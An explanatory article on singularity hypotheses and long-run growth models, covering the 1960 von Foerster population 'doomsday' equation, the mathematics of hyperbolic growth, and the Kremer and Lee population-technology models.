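# Singularity hypotheses and the models of long-run world growth that test them

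## What a singularity is and how growth curves reach one

A singularity hypothesis is a claim that growth in population, output, technology or machine intelligence speeds itself up until change is too fast to fit earlier patterns. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value, such as x = 0 for 1/x. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to human history in a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before.

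The word has since picked up many meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine and mentioned critics who would rather drop the term. One of the nine defines the singularity as the moment when technical change starts to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. Four meanings matter for the models of long-run growth, and they need different evidence.

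### Four claims under one name

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change. In a 2005 passage reprinted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he describes a future period of technical change so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. He argues that each technology helps people build the next one, and that successful technologies attract more money. A measured quantity, such as computing power per dollar, would support this if it kept doubling at least as fast as before through several changes of underlying technology. Kurzweil also uses lists of turning points in history as evidence. A flattening curve is only weak evidence against his view because, in Sandberg's summary of the argument, any single method eventually runs out and another replaces it. A critic therefore has to show that no other method took over.

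Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described the singularity as a horizon beyond which prediction fails. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is a point where "our models must be discarded", and he expected it between 2005 and 2030. The signs he named included automation of higher and higher jobs, and radical ideas becoming commonplace within months. A sign against would be computer hardware that stops improving because nobody can automate the design work. These signs are evidence about whether such an intelligence will arrive, but not much evidence about whether anyone could forecast what follows. The strong version of the claim that nobody could is doubtful, because someone who cannot guess a chess computer's next move can still forecast that it will win.

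In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Measurements showing that AI speeds up AI research, and that each gain brings the next one sooner, would support this idea. It would count against the idea if later gains took longer than earlier ones even with the machines' help. Good thought such a machine would probably exist before 2000, but his error about the date is only weak evidence against the mechanism.

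A finite-time singularity is a date at which a model's equation gives an infinite value. It does not require thinking machines. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues derived one from world population figures, dated 13 November 2026. This is the easiest of the four claims to check because it is about the shape of a curve. The percentage growth rate should rise as the total rises. World output is harder to judge, but population fails this test. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

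People often conflate these claims. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of the first three support one another while the strong versions conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can see past that arrival. It also contradicts Good's claim, since machines that think at the speed of transistors should improve chips faster than Moore's law predicts.

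*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) separates a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, from a strong, finite-time one, in which it goes to infinity by a definite date. Linear progress would be enough for the weak kind, so even a correct forecast of superhuman AI is not by itself evidence that any growth curve is heading for infinity.

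### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long. At 3% a year, a quantity doubles about every 23 years, however large it already is. Exponential growth can be slow, as in a savings account that earns 1% interest, although in everyday speech "exponential" just means "very fast".

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The main example is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Roodman, an economist then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, puts GWP in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people living on $400 each. By 2019 it was about $74 trillion. GWP therefore doubled about fifteen and a half times in 12,000 years,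 or once every 775 years on average, but the most recent doubling took only 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. The early figures are rough population estimates multiplied by a guess at bare subsistence income, but no plausible correction would make the growth rate constant.

Hyperbolic growth is the kind of superexponential growth in which the growth rate rises as a power of the size already reached. The equation is

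dy/dt = s y^(1+B)

where y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B is the scale effect. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s y^B. With B = 0 the growth rate is just s, and growth is exponential. With B = 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. In between lies B = 0.55, the estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE from Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, with a standard error of 0.05. There each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

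For B above zero the equation takes only a few lines to solve. Put everything with y on one side:

y^(−1−B) dy = s dt

Integrate from the present size y₀ at time 0 to the size y at time t:

(y₀^(−B) − y^(−B)) / B = s t

Rearrange for y:

y = (y₀^(−B) − s B t)^(−1/B)

The bracket starts out positive and shrinks at a steady pace. Since y equals the bracket raised to a negative power, y grows without limit as the bracket nears zero, and it gets there at the time

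T = y₀^(−B) / (s B) = 1 / (B g)

because s y₀^B is the present growth rate g. The constant s has dropped out, and so have the units in which anyone measures the economy. All that matters is how fast it is growing now and how strongly growth responds to size. The same relation holds at every later moment as well, so when half of the remaining time has gone, the growth rate has doubled.

World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, a figure Davidson (2021) uses as the baseline in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. With g = 0.03 and B = 0.55, the time left before the singularity, T, is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, so it multiplies the time left by 2^(−0.55), or about 0.68. The first doubling therefore takes 32% of the 61 years, about 19 years, and each later doubling takes 0.68 times as long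 as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into 61 years for the same reason that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1.

| Scale effect B | First four doublings (years) | Growth reaches 30% a year | Infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23, 23, 23, 23 | never | never |
| 0.55 | 19, 13, 9, 6 | after 55 years | after 61 years |
| 1 | 17, 8, 4, 2 | after 30 years | after 33 years |

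The 30% column marks what economists in this debate call explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as growth of GWP above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At that pace the world economy doubles every two to three years. In the example with B = 0.55, growth reaches 30% six years before output becomes infinite, when output is about 66 times its present level. With B = 1, growth reaches 30% when output is only ten times its present level.

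The date of the singularity is sensitive to both B and the starting growth rate. If B stays at 0.55 but growth starts at 2% a year, T is 91 years instead of 61. Only a B above zero gives a singularity, but with B at 0.01 and the original starting growth rate, it takes 3,300 years to arrive. For anyone thinking about this century, that is in practice the same as no singularity, so the size of B matters much more than whether it is exactly zero.

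If growth starts much faster, the singularity comes much sooner. Kendiukhov works an example with B = 1 in which AI takes over from human engineers once it has matched them. The example measures intelligence by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, a continuous growth rate of about 46% a year. Intelligence therefore becomes infinite 1/0.46, or a little over two, years after the takeover. Kendiukhov offers this as an illustration, and it can't be much more than that because processor speed is a poor measure of engineering ability.

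Growth can also be superexponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI that helps to build better AI, gives the simple case dy/dt = y log(y). The growth rate is the logarithm of y, which rises more slowly than any positive power of y. The solution is an exponential of an exponential, which soon becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil did much to popularize the word "singularity", but his law has no finite-time singularity either, at least in Sandberg's summary, where the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

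If dy/dt = f(y), the time the quantity takes to grow from its present size y₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(y) from y₀ upwards. There is a singularity if and only if this integral is finite. For the power-law equation it is finite whenever B is above zero, which is why "faster than exponential" and "heading for infinity" tend to be treated as the same thing in models built on that equation.

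Data alone cannot show that growth will reach a singularity, because the integral runs over all sizes up to infinity and observations cover only a finite range. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Forethought points out that if growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the curve would be roughly e^(0.05t²), which is finite at all times, even though a hyperbola would be a natural guess from the first three months. A good hyperbolic fit to past data is evidence that growth has accelerated, but predicting a singularity from it requires assuming that the same formula holds at sizes nobody has observed.

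### What an infinity in a model means

Hardly anyone believes that output or intelligence will become infinite. Sandberg could name one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory concerns the final state of a collapsing universe. The infinity marks the limit of the model, since some cause the equation leaves out has to take over before the predicted date. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom both Sandberg and Roodman quote, wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

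The date T is the latest possible date for the equation to fail, not a forecast of when the change will come. The equation can fail much earlier and undramatically. The population equation pointed to 2026, but population growth began to slow after 1968, nearly sixty years earlier. In the worked example, a T of 61 years is compatible both with an economy that grows 66-fold before something stops it and with one whose growth never rises above 3%.

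Some economists go further and reject any growth equation that reaches infinity in finite time. Robert Solow, whose work in the 1950s founded modern growth theory, joked that exceeding any bound eventually is different from exceeding any stated bound "before Christmas". Sandberg describes a paper that formally ruled out both infinite knowledge in finite time and knowledge that starts from zero at some date in the past. Within the power-law family, only exactly exponential growth meets both conditions.

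Sandberg answers that nobody should require a highly simplified model to hold for all time. This seems right, and exponential models would fail the same requirement. Even a civilisation that spread through space at the speed of light would gain resources only as the cube of time, so exponential growth in anything that uses up resources must end. Economists still use the exponential model because it works over the range where they apply it.

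In one of Roodman's simulations, the economy draws on a stock of natural resources that the sun slowly renews and production depletes. Output takes off much as it does in the explosive models, then falls to zero as the resource stock collapses. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, partly because the people in it never change their behaviour as the resources run down. Still, it shows that a model can produce accelerating growth without any quantity becoming infinite if it includes a limit.

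Dropping the assumption that growth happens at every instant also removes the infinity. Real growth comes in steps, because a factory must be built or an AI system trained before it can contribute. Roodman gives a small example in which an economy starts with one unit of every input, technology included, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by the amount of the last output, and output is the square of the input level. Inputs go from 1 to 2 to 6, and output goes from 1 to 4 to 36, then to 1,764 and about 3.3 million in the next two generations. The continuous version of the same rule, dx/dt = x², goes to infinity at the end of the first generation, when the stepwise economy's output has only quadrupled.

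The steps remove the infinity and delay the rise considerably, but each generation still multiplies output by more than the last (by 4, then 9, then 49). Steps of fixed length always rule out a singularity, because only finitely many fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Forethought shows that a stepwise process reaches a singularity only if the quantity grows without bound and the steps shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on shorten quickly enough, but steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their sum has no limit.

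Forethought thinks it very unlikely that the time needed to produce a better AI system can shrink towards zero, and the same must be true of most things an economy makes. A minimum time changes only the end of the growth curve. If world output in the example with B = 0.55 could never double in less than a year, the limit would first take effect at the ninth doubling, about 58 years from now, when output would already be 256 times as large as today. From then on, growth would be exponential, at 100% a year.

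### Outside and inside views

Whether the hyperbolic equation deserves any weight as a forecast depends on what kind of evidence one trusts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways to forecast. An inside view is based on the particulars of the case, such as the causes at work now. An outside view is based instead on the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. They found that adding an outside view to an inside one makes forecasts more accurate.

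The inside and outside views give very different forecasts for the world economy. Roodman's version of the inside view starts from population, whose growth slows from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and the faster growth of poorer countries looks like temporary catch-up. Together these suggest world growth of 2.5% a year or less. The outside view extrapolates from how growth has changed with the size of the economy since 10,000 BCE. In the figures Davidson uses, growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% in a few decades. In the median projection of Roodman's fitted model, output becomes infinite in 2047.

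The formula T = 1/(B g) shows that the long record and recent data imply different growth rates for the present as well as the future. In 2019, the last year of Roodman's data, the projected singularity in 2047 was 28 years away. Ignoring the model's random shocks, a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches a singularity in 28 years should be growing by about 6.5% a year. The world economy was growing at roughly half that rate.

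One reason is that the outside view treats twelve thousand years as a single process, while someone reasoning from causes knows that an important cause has changed. For most of history, more output led to more people, and more people led to more inventions. More output stopped leading to more people with the demographic transition, the fall in death rates and then in birth rates as societies grow richer. Davidson dates this change to about 1880 and uses it to explain why growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating soon afterwards.

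But the outside view also includes the base rate from more than a century of steady growth, a shorter but much better measured record. Davidson would rely on the recent trend for the near future and give the long-run trend more weight in more distant forecasts, which seems sensible up to a point. The long record is a good argument against treating today's growth rate as permanent. It is a weak basis for predicting the date of a singularity, because the date depends on a relation between size and growth that the last few decades have not followed.

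An inside view need not be the cautious one, either. If a lack of extra people ended the acceleration, AI that does the work of people might restart it. The usual term is transformative AI, which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the essay's more detailed definition, AI could qualify by doing all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could also qualify by being able to do, at similar cost, the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016 or more than half of the world's wages, or by driving the transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

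Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, by contrast, defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, as AI that raises GWP growth to 20–30% a year. This makes transformative AI and explosive growth nearly the same thing. Under Karnofsky's definition, AI could be transformative without causing explosive growth. For example, it might transform the world by changing who holds power, perhaps through surveillance, with little effect on measured output. The distinction matters because forecasts of AI's economic effect differ so widely. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) compare the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years with forecasts of world growth above 30% in a single year.

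## The 1960 population equation that pointed to 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve reached infinity late in 2026. The journal *Science* published their paper, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", on 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

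### People as a coalition against nature

If N is the number of people and a is the birth rate minus the death rate, then dN/dt = aN. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey. If a falls linearly with N, the population follows the S-shaped logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes quite well.

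Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they communicate. Animals that cannot communicate are in something close to a zero-sum game, where one animal's gain is another's loss. People can form coalitions, and as the coalitions merge, the whole population comes to act as a single player in a two-person game against nature. A bigger coalition plays better, so a should rise with N. The paper assumes

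a = a₀ N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to be estimated from the data. This is the power-law growth equation with a scale effect B of 1/k, and its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ is the date of the singularity, which the paper calls "doomsday".

The paper's only support for the coalition idea is the growth of cities, social organisation and mass communication. A good fit to population data could not confirm the idea either, because any other cause that made the growth rate rise with N in the same way would produce the same curve.

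### The fit

The three collected 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, after throwing out those that seemed to be copied from one another. Least squares gave these values:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹

The typical (root mean square) error was about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate a is almost exactly proportional to the population N, which is a much stronger dependence than the "weak function" of N the paper had introduced.

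The decimals in 2026.87 correspond to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. A date rounded to a hundredth of a year covers about four days, so it would include a given birthday by chance about one time in ninety. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. The estimate was uncertain by five and a half years either way, so the exact day had no significance.

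The doubling time follows from the solution. Write τ for the time left until t₀. For the population to double, τ must shrink to some smaller value τ′ such that (τ/τ′)^k = 2, which gives τ′ = τ × 2^(−1/k). The doubling time is the difference:

τ − τ′ = τ (1 − 2^(−1/k))

With k = 0.990 this is 0.504τ, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The paper has the same formula but prints the result as 0.445τ, which would need a k of about 1.18. The printed figure looks like a slip or a misprint and does not affect the date. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling should have taken 34 years, and the one after that 17.

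The early data are a more serious problem. For the year 0, the fitted curve gives about 95 million people, while *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives about 300 million. An error that large at just one of the 24 points would raise the typical error to at least 14%, so the early estimates in the 1960 collection must have been much lower than 300 million. Nobody counted the world's people in the year 0, so either figure could be wrong, but the claim that a single curve held for two thousand years depends on the lower early estimates.

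### When the curve and the world parted

The curve was fitted only to data up to 1960, so its values for later years are predictions. The table compares the curve with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Curve | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

World population stayed above the curve for about thirty years. In 1974 the excess was about 14%, twice the typical error of the original fit. The historian Alan MacEachern, in an article reprinted by SciTechDaily as *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says population fell below the curve around 1993. According to a conference abstract from the Canadian Mathematical Society (2010), population was still ahead in 1994, the halfway point, but by 2010 the data no longer supported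 the model. A small disagreement is expected because revising the population estimates by 1.4% moves the crossing by a year.

The growth rate fell behind the curve much earlier. The curve's growth rate is k/τ, which was 1.7% in 1968, when the actual rate peaked at 2.1%. By 1980 the curve's rate had reached 2.1%, and the world's population has never grown faster than that. Around 1988 the curve's rate was 2.5% and actual growth was about 1.8%, according to Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024), which puts the recent rate at about 0.85%. The total population stayed above the curve into the 1990s only because it had built up a lead earlier.

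Anyone who watched only the total population could therefore think the equation was doing better than ever. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in Umpleby, *Papers on World Population*). The title was accurate, but by then the growth rate had been falling for nearly twenty years.

### How the choice of period moves the date

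With k = 1, the inverse of the population, 1/N, falls along a straight line, and the singularity is the date at which the line reaches zero. Two population figures are enough to fix the line. If there were N₁ people at time t₁ and N₂ at time t₂, then

t₀ = (N₂t₂ − N₁t₁) / (N₂ − N₁)

The next table applies this to the population milestones that Johansen and Sornette list, with the UN figure for 2024 added at the end.

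| From | To | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion in year 0 | 0.6 billion in 1600 | 3200 |
| 0.6 billion in 1600 | 1 billion in 1804 | 2110 |
| 1 billion in 1804 | 2 billion in 1927 | 2050 |
| 2 billion in 1927 | 3 billion in 1960 | 2026 |
| 3 billion in 1960 | 4 billion in 1974 | 2016 |
| 4 billion in 1974 | 5 billion in 1987 | 2039 |
| 5 billion in 1987 | 6 billion in 1999 | 2059 |
| 6 billion in 1999 | 8.2 billion in 2024 | 2092 |

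If population had followed one hyperbola throughout, every row would give the same date. But the date moves earlier until the 1970s, then moves later by 76 years over the half-century to 2024. The decades just before the paper appeared give 2026. The match to the exact year is partly luck, because the milestones are round numbers.

The table also casts doubt on the paper's most persuasive passage, which claims that, from the evidence of their own day, Charlemagne could have forecast the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But if there were 300 million people in the year 0 and 600 million in 1600, Elizabeth's advisers would have been more than a thousand years out.

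Yakovenko reaches nearly the same result with a proper fit to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Until about 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially and very slowly, by a factor of 2.7 every 2,800 years. After that, growth accelerated along the curve

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

where T and C are constants. While N is small the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential, and once N is large the second term makes it hyperbolic. This fits the data up to about 1700, with a singularity in 3130. Around 1700, C dropped to about a quarter of its earlier value, the yearly increase in population roughly quadrupled, and the singularity moved to 2030. Yakovenko attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

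So modern data roughly confirm von Foerster's date, but with a hyperbola that held for three centuries instead of twenty. This matters for any forecast because if the constants changed by a factor of four once, for reasons outside the equation, they could change again.

Extending the data past 1960 also moves the date. When Johansen and Sornette fitted a power law to UN figures from the year 0 to 1998 and left the exponent free, the singularity fell at about 2078, with an exponent of 1.9 instead of 0.99. They warn that many combinations of date and exponent fit almost equally well. A later date flattens the curve over the range of the data and a larger exponent steepens it, so the two can largely cancel out. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* has an interactive version of the equation in which a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well, with k = 1.17.

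To narrow the range, Johansen and Sornette added a wave to the curve, with cycles that get shorter as the singularity approaches. They then refitted it to eight versions of the data, adding or removing a few points at either end. Seven versions gave a date of 2052 ± 10 years, and the one that stopped in 1970 gave a clearly different date. The wave cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size, but it also added three free parameters to a model fitted to a short data series. The physicists note that population figures for past centuries all come from statistical models, so a wave in the figures may not reflect a wave in the actual population.

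They also report the same date for the world economy, but this agreement is weaker than it sounds. For world output, they tried only the fixed dates 2040, 2050 and 2060, fitted the logarithm of output instead of output itself, and judged the fits satisfactory. The matching date of 2053 comes from the Dow Jones index of American share prices. They fitted the index with a still more flexible formula and discarded most of the solutions because the parameters looked unreasonable.

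Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and they took this as a sign that the singularity was near. They compared it to a coin spinning down on a table, whose wobble speeds up until friction stops it. The peak came about 80 years before their predicted date, which is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. Real singularities do end like this, but if slowing growth counts as evidence that one is coming, it is hard to see what population figure could count against it.

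Yakovenko describes the slowdown with a formula that replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The fall is steep because the formula's symmetry makes the decline a near mirror image of the rise. The formula doesn't use birth or death rates. Südostschweiz's *Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026* (2026) reports that the UN's 2024 projection peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Berliner Zeitung's *Forscher berechneten 1960 den Weltuntergang* (2026) reports that the population had already reached about 8.3 billion by the week of the predicted doomsday. That is above Yakovenko's maximum, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's.

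The date also changes with the growth law. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) lets the growth rate depend exponentially on population, and treats von Foerster's formula as an approximation to this. In its fit to 1929–1978, population reaches infinity as early as 2053. From about 1970 onwards, the best fit has a growth rate that falls as population rises, so there is no singularity.

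### The demographers' objections

In letters that *Science* printed in reply, critics called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Demographers pointed out that the population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, an objection repeated in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). This does little to discredit the equation. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time, so the doubling time would have fallen to nine months only in mid-2025, when the population would have been about 120 billion.

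Two years after the paper, the demographer Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". But the population stayed above the curve for three decades. In a 2026 *Science* essay quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall writes that hyperbolic growth beat the conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

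The replies to the critics carried all three names, but von Foerster wrote them alone, according to *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, in which MacEachern draws on von Foerster's private papers. The replies defended the mathematics and the conclusion. One obvious defence was already in the paper's subtitle, which makes the infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for the past two thousand years, and so isn't a forecast. But the main text does make a forecast when it says "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

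The paper justifies its extrapolation by a principle it calls "adequate technology". In the paper's argument, people had always managed to feed their growing numbers, through several technological revolutions, with only small deviations from the curve. Since the principle had held for more than 100 generations, it should hold for at least three more. This is the basis for the paper's best-known line, that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death".

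It is still unclear how seriously von Foerster meant any of this. He had trained as a magician before he left Austria, and MacEachern found that he was eventually fooled by deadpan humor himself. *Science* sent him a letter it planned to print, and he wrote a withering rebuttal before learning that the letter was a joke and having to revise his reply in a hurry.

The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat" that would hold population steady, much as a thermostat holds temperature. Since nobody wants shorter lives, it would have to control births. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate roughly in half, to a little over two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. MacEachern thinks von Foerster may have been betting that women who were free to decide would have fewer children, and that he was right. The equation doesn't predict this decline, because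 nothing in it allows growth to slow as population rises.

### The verdicts of November 2026

By the time the date arrived, newspapers in several countries had written about the paper, and it was the subject of a two-day "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, von Foerster's birthplace. In an essay published in October, Birchenall finds no fault with the mathematics and credits von Foerster with seeing how important accelerating growth was. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Birchenall argues that the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as timeless universal laws.

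Birchenall has an example from much earlier. Someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated from the trend since the start of farming would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000. The essay ends with a mock forecast in the other direction, which applies Japan's yearly population loss of 0.77% to the whole world and has the last person gone by 5 May 3108. (A steady 0.77% loss would still leave about two million people then, so there must be more to the calculation than the press reports give.)

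The warning is fair, but every forecast extends some pattern from the past, and the warning doesn't identify which patterns are likely to break. Knowing what caused the acceleration helps with that. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, thinks the curve fits remarkably well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. In Heute's *Physiker sagte Weltuntergang für 13. November voraus* (2026), he attributes the acceleration mainly to falling mortality, especially among children, and adds that this could not go on without limit.

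In the early 1960s there were about 35 births a year for every thousand people. At that rate, even with no deaths, the population would have grown by only about 3.5% a year. The curve requires growth above that limit from 1999 onwards.

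## Models in which population and technology speed each other up

Von Foerster's only explanation for accelerating population growth was that people form coalitions. Economists later offered a more specific cause. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combined two earlier arguments. Thomas Malthus had argued that the level of technology limits how many people can live, so better farming eventually produces more people and no lasting rise in income. In 1960, Simon Kuznets argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors.

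More inventors help everyone because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for others. A million farmers can use the same plough design at once, even though each needs a separate plough, and working out the design takes the same work however many farmers use it. If the population doubles and each person is as inventive as before, everyone gets twice as many new ideas.

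### Deriving the hyperbola

Let p be the population and A the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, Kremer writes output as A p^α, where α is between 0 and 1, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Income per head is then

w = A p^(α−1)

Population grows when income is above some subsistence level w* and shrinks when it is below. In the simplest version of the model this adjustment is instant, so income always equals w*, and

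p = (A / w*)^(1/(1−α))

Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. With α = 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Next comes invention. If each person raises the level of technology by the same small proportion h per year, technology grows at the rate h p. Multiplying by 1/(1−α) gives the growth rate of population:

(dp/dt) / p = h p / (1−α)

With a scale effect B of 1, this is almost exactly von Foerster's equation, but each step now depends on a claim that researchers can check separately.

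Evidence from before industrialization supports the Malthusian step fairly well. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries between the years 1 and 1500. Better land and technology went with denser populations but had no significant effect on income per head.

The invention step is less secure, because it assumes that a given number of people always raises technology by the same percentage. A more general idea production function is

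dA/dt = h p^ψ A^φ

Here φ says how existing technology affects further invention. A value of 1 gives the simple model, and a lower value means that each further percentage gain takes more work. The exponent ψ says how strongly invention depends on the number of people. Substituting the Malthusian population gives

B = ψ − (1−φ)(1−α)

For example, if φ is 0 and ψ is 1, B is 2/3. Each percentage gain in technology then gets harder as technology advances, but population still grows toward infinity because the number of inventors grows faster than the difficulty.

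### Lee's acceleration without a singularity

The demographer Ronald Lee had already joined the two ideas in 1988, in a model whose growth accelerates forever without reaching a singularity, like the earlier example dy/dt = y log(y). As Roodman explains, Lee made the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels. Each doubling of the population therefore adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology, whereas in Kremer's simple model it doubles that rate. A population that grows from 4 million to 4 billion doubles about ten times, which multiplies the growth rate of technology by about a thousand in Kremer's model but adds only about ten equal increments to it in Lee's.

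Whether this loop leads to a singularity therefore depends on the formula chosen. Kremer's data favour a growth rate close to proportional to population size. In the data, population growth rose from 0.0045% a year after 10,000 BCE to 2% in the 1960s. A one-variable version of Lee's rule that matches both rates gives about 1.1% for the year 1, while a proportional rule scaled to the 1960s gives 0.11%. Kremer's figure for the two centuries after the year 1 is 0.06%. The comparison is crude, because Lee's full model has two variables and can fit a wider range of growth paths. Lee also meant the model only for an early stage of growth, when new technology could still overcome shortages of natural resources.

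Kremer also disagrees with Lee about why people adopt new techniques. Lee followed the economist Ester Boserup, who thought that people do so when crowding forces them to. Kremer replies that rising incomes should then have slowed invention, but incomes and invention rose together over most of history.

### A million years of population estimates

Kremer tested the model on population estimates from 1,000,000 BCE, when there were perhaps 125,000 members of *Homo erectus*, to 1990. The test compares the population growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at the start of that period. The growth rate rose by 0.504 percentage points for each extra billion people (standard error 0.037), and it was close to zero when population was close to zero. If technology had improved at a steady pace of its own, the growth rate would not have depended on population. Three other published sets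 of population estimates gave increases of between 0.50 and 0.82 percentage points per billion people.

At a slope of 0.504 percentage points per billion people, the 1960 population of 3.02 billion should have been growing by 1.52% a year. The formula T = 1/(B g) then puts the singularity 66 years later, in 2026. This matches von Foerster's date partly by luck. When Kremer used periods of roughly 200 years, the slope rose to 1.11, which would put the singularity around 1990. Kremer expected a higher slope because growth speeds up within such long periods.

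Kremer then estimated the exponent from growth rates up to 1960, giving longer periods more weight. The result was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. At that value, each doubling of the population would multiply its growth rate by about 2.3. The estimate is just under two standard errors above 1, the value in the simple model, so it is barely compatible with that model. Three versions with other end dates or weights give estimates from 0.91 to 1.43, and Kremer warns that a wide range of values fits almost equally well.

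The ancient figures are rough, but random errors in them would tend to hide the relation. An estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. More seriously, the slope fits the early millennia badly. At half a percentage point of growth per billion people, the 4 million people of 10,000 BCE would have become 5 million by the year 1, while Kremer's own table has 170 million. This barely affects the regression because the growth rate is off by less than 0.04 percentage points a year, but over ten thousand years that error compounds to a 34-fold difference in population.

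Population growth also did not rise steadily. It was 0.14% a year after 1000 BCE, when the world had 50 million people, and zero between 200 and 400 CE, when it had 190 million. Kremer finds some sign of a higher baseline growth rate before 200 BCE and suggests that people were still settling new land. The test is therefore good evidence that growth accelerated over the long run, but weak evidence that a single equation describes the whole period.

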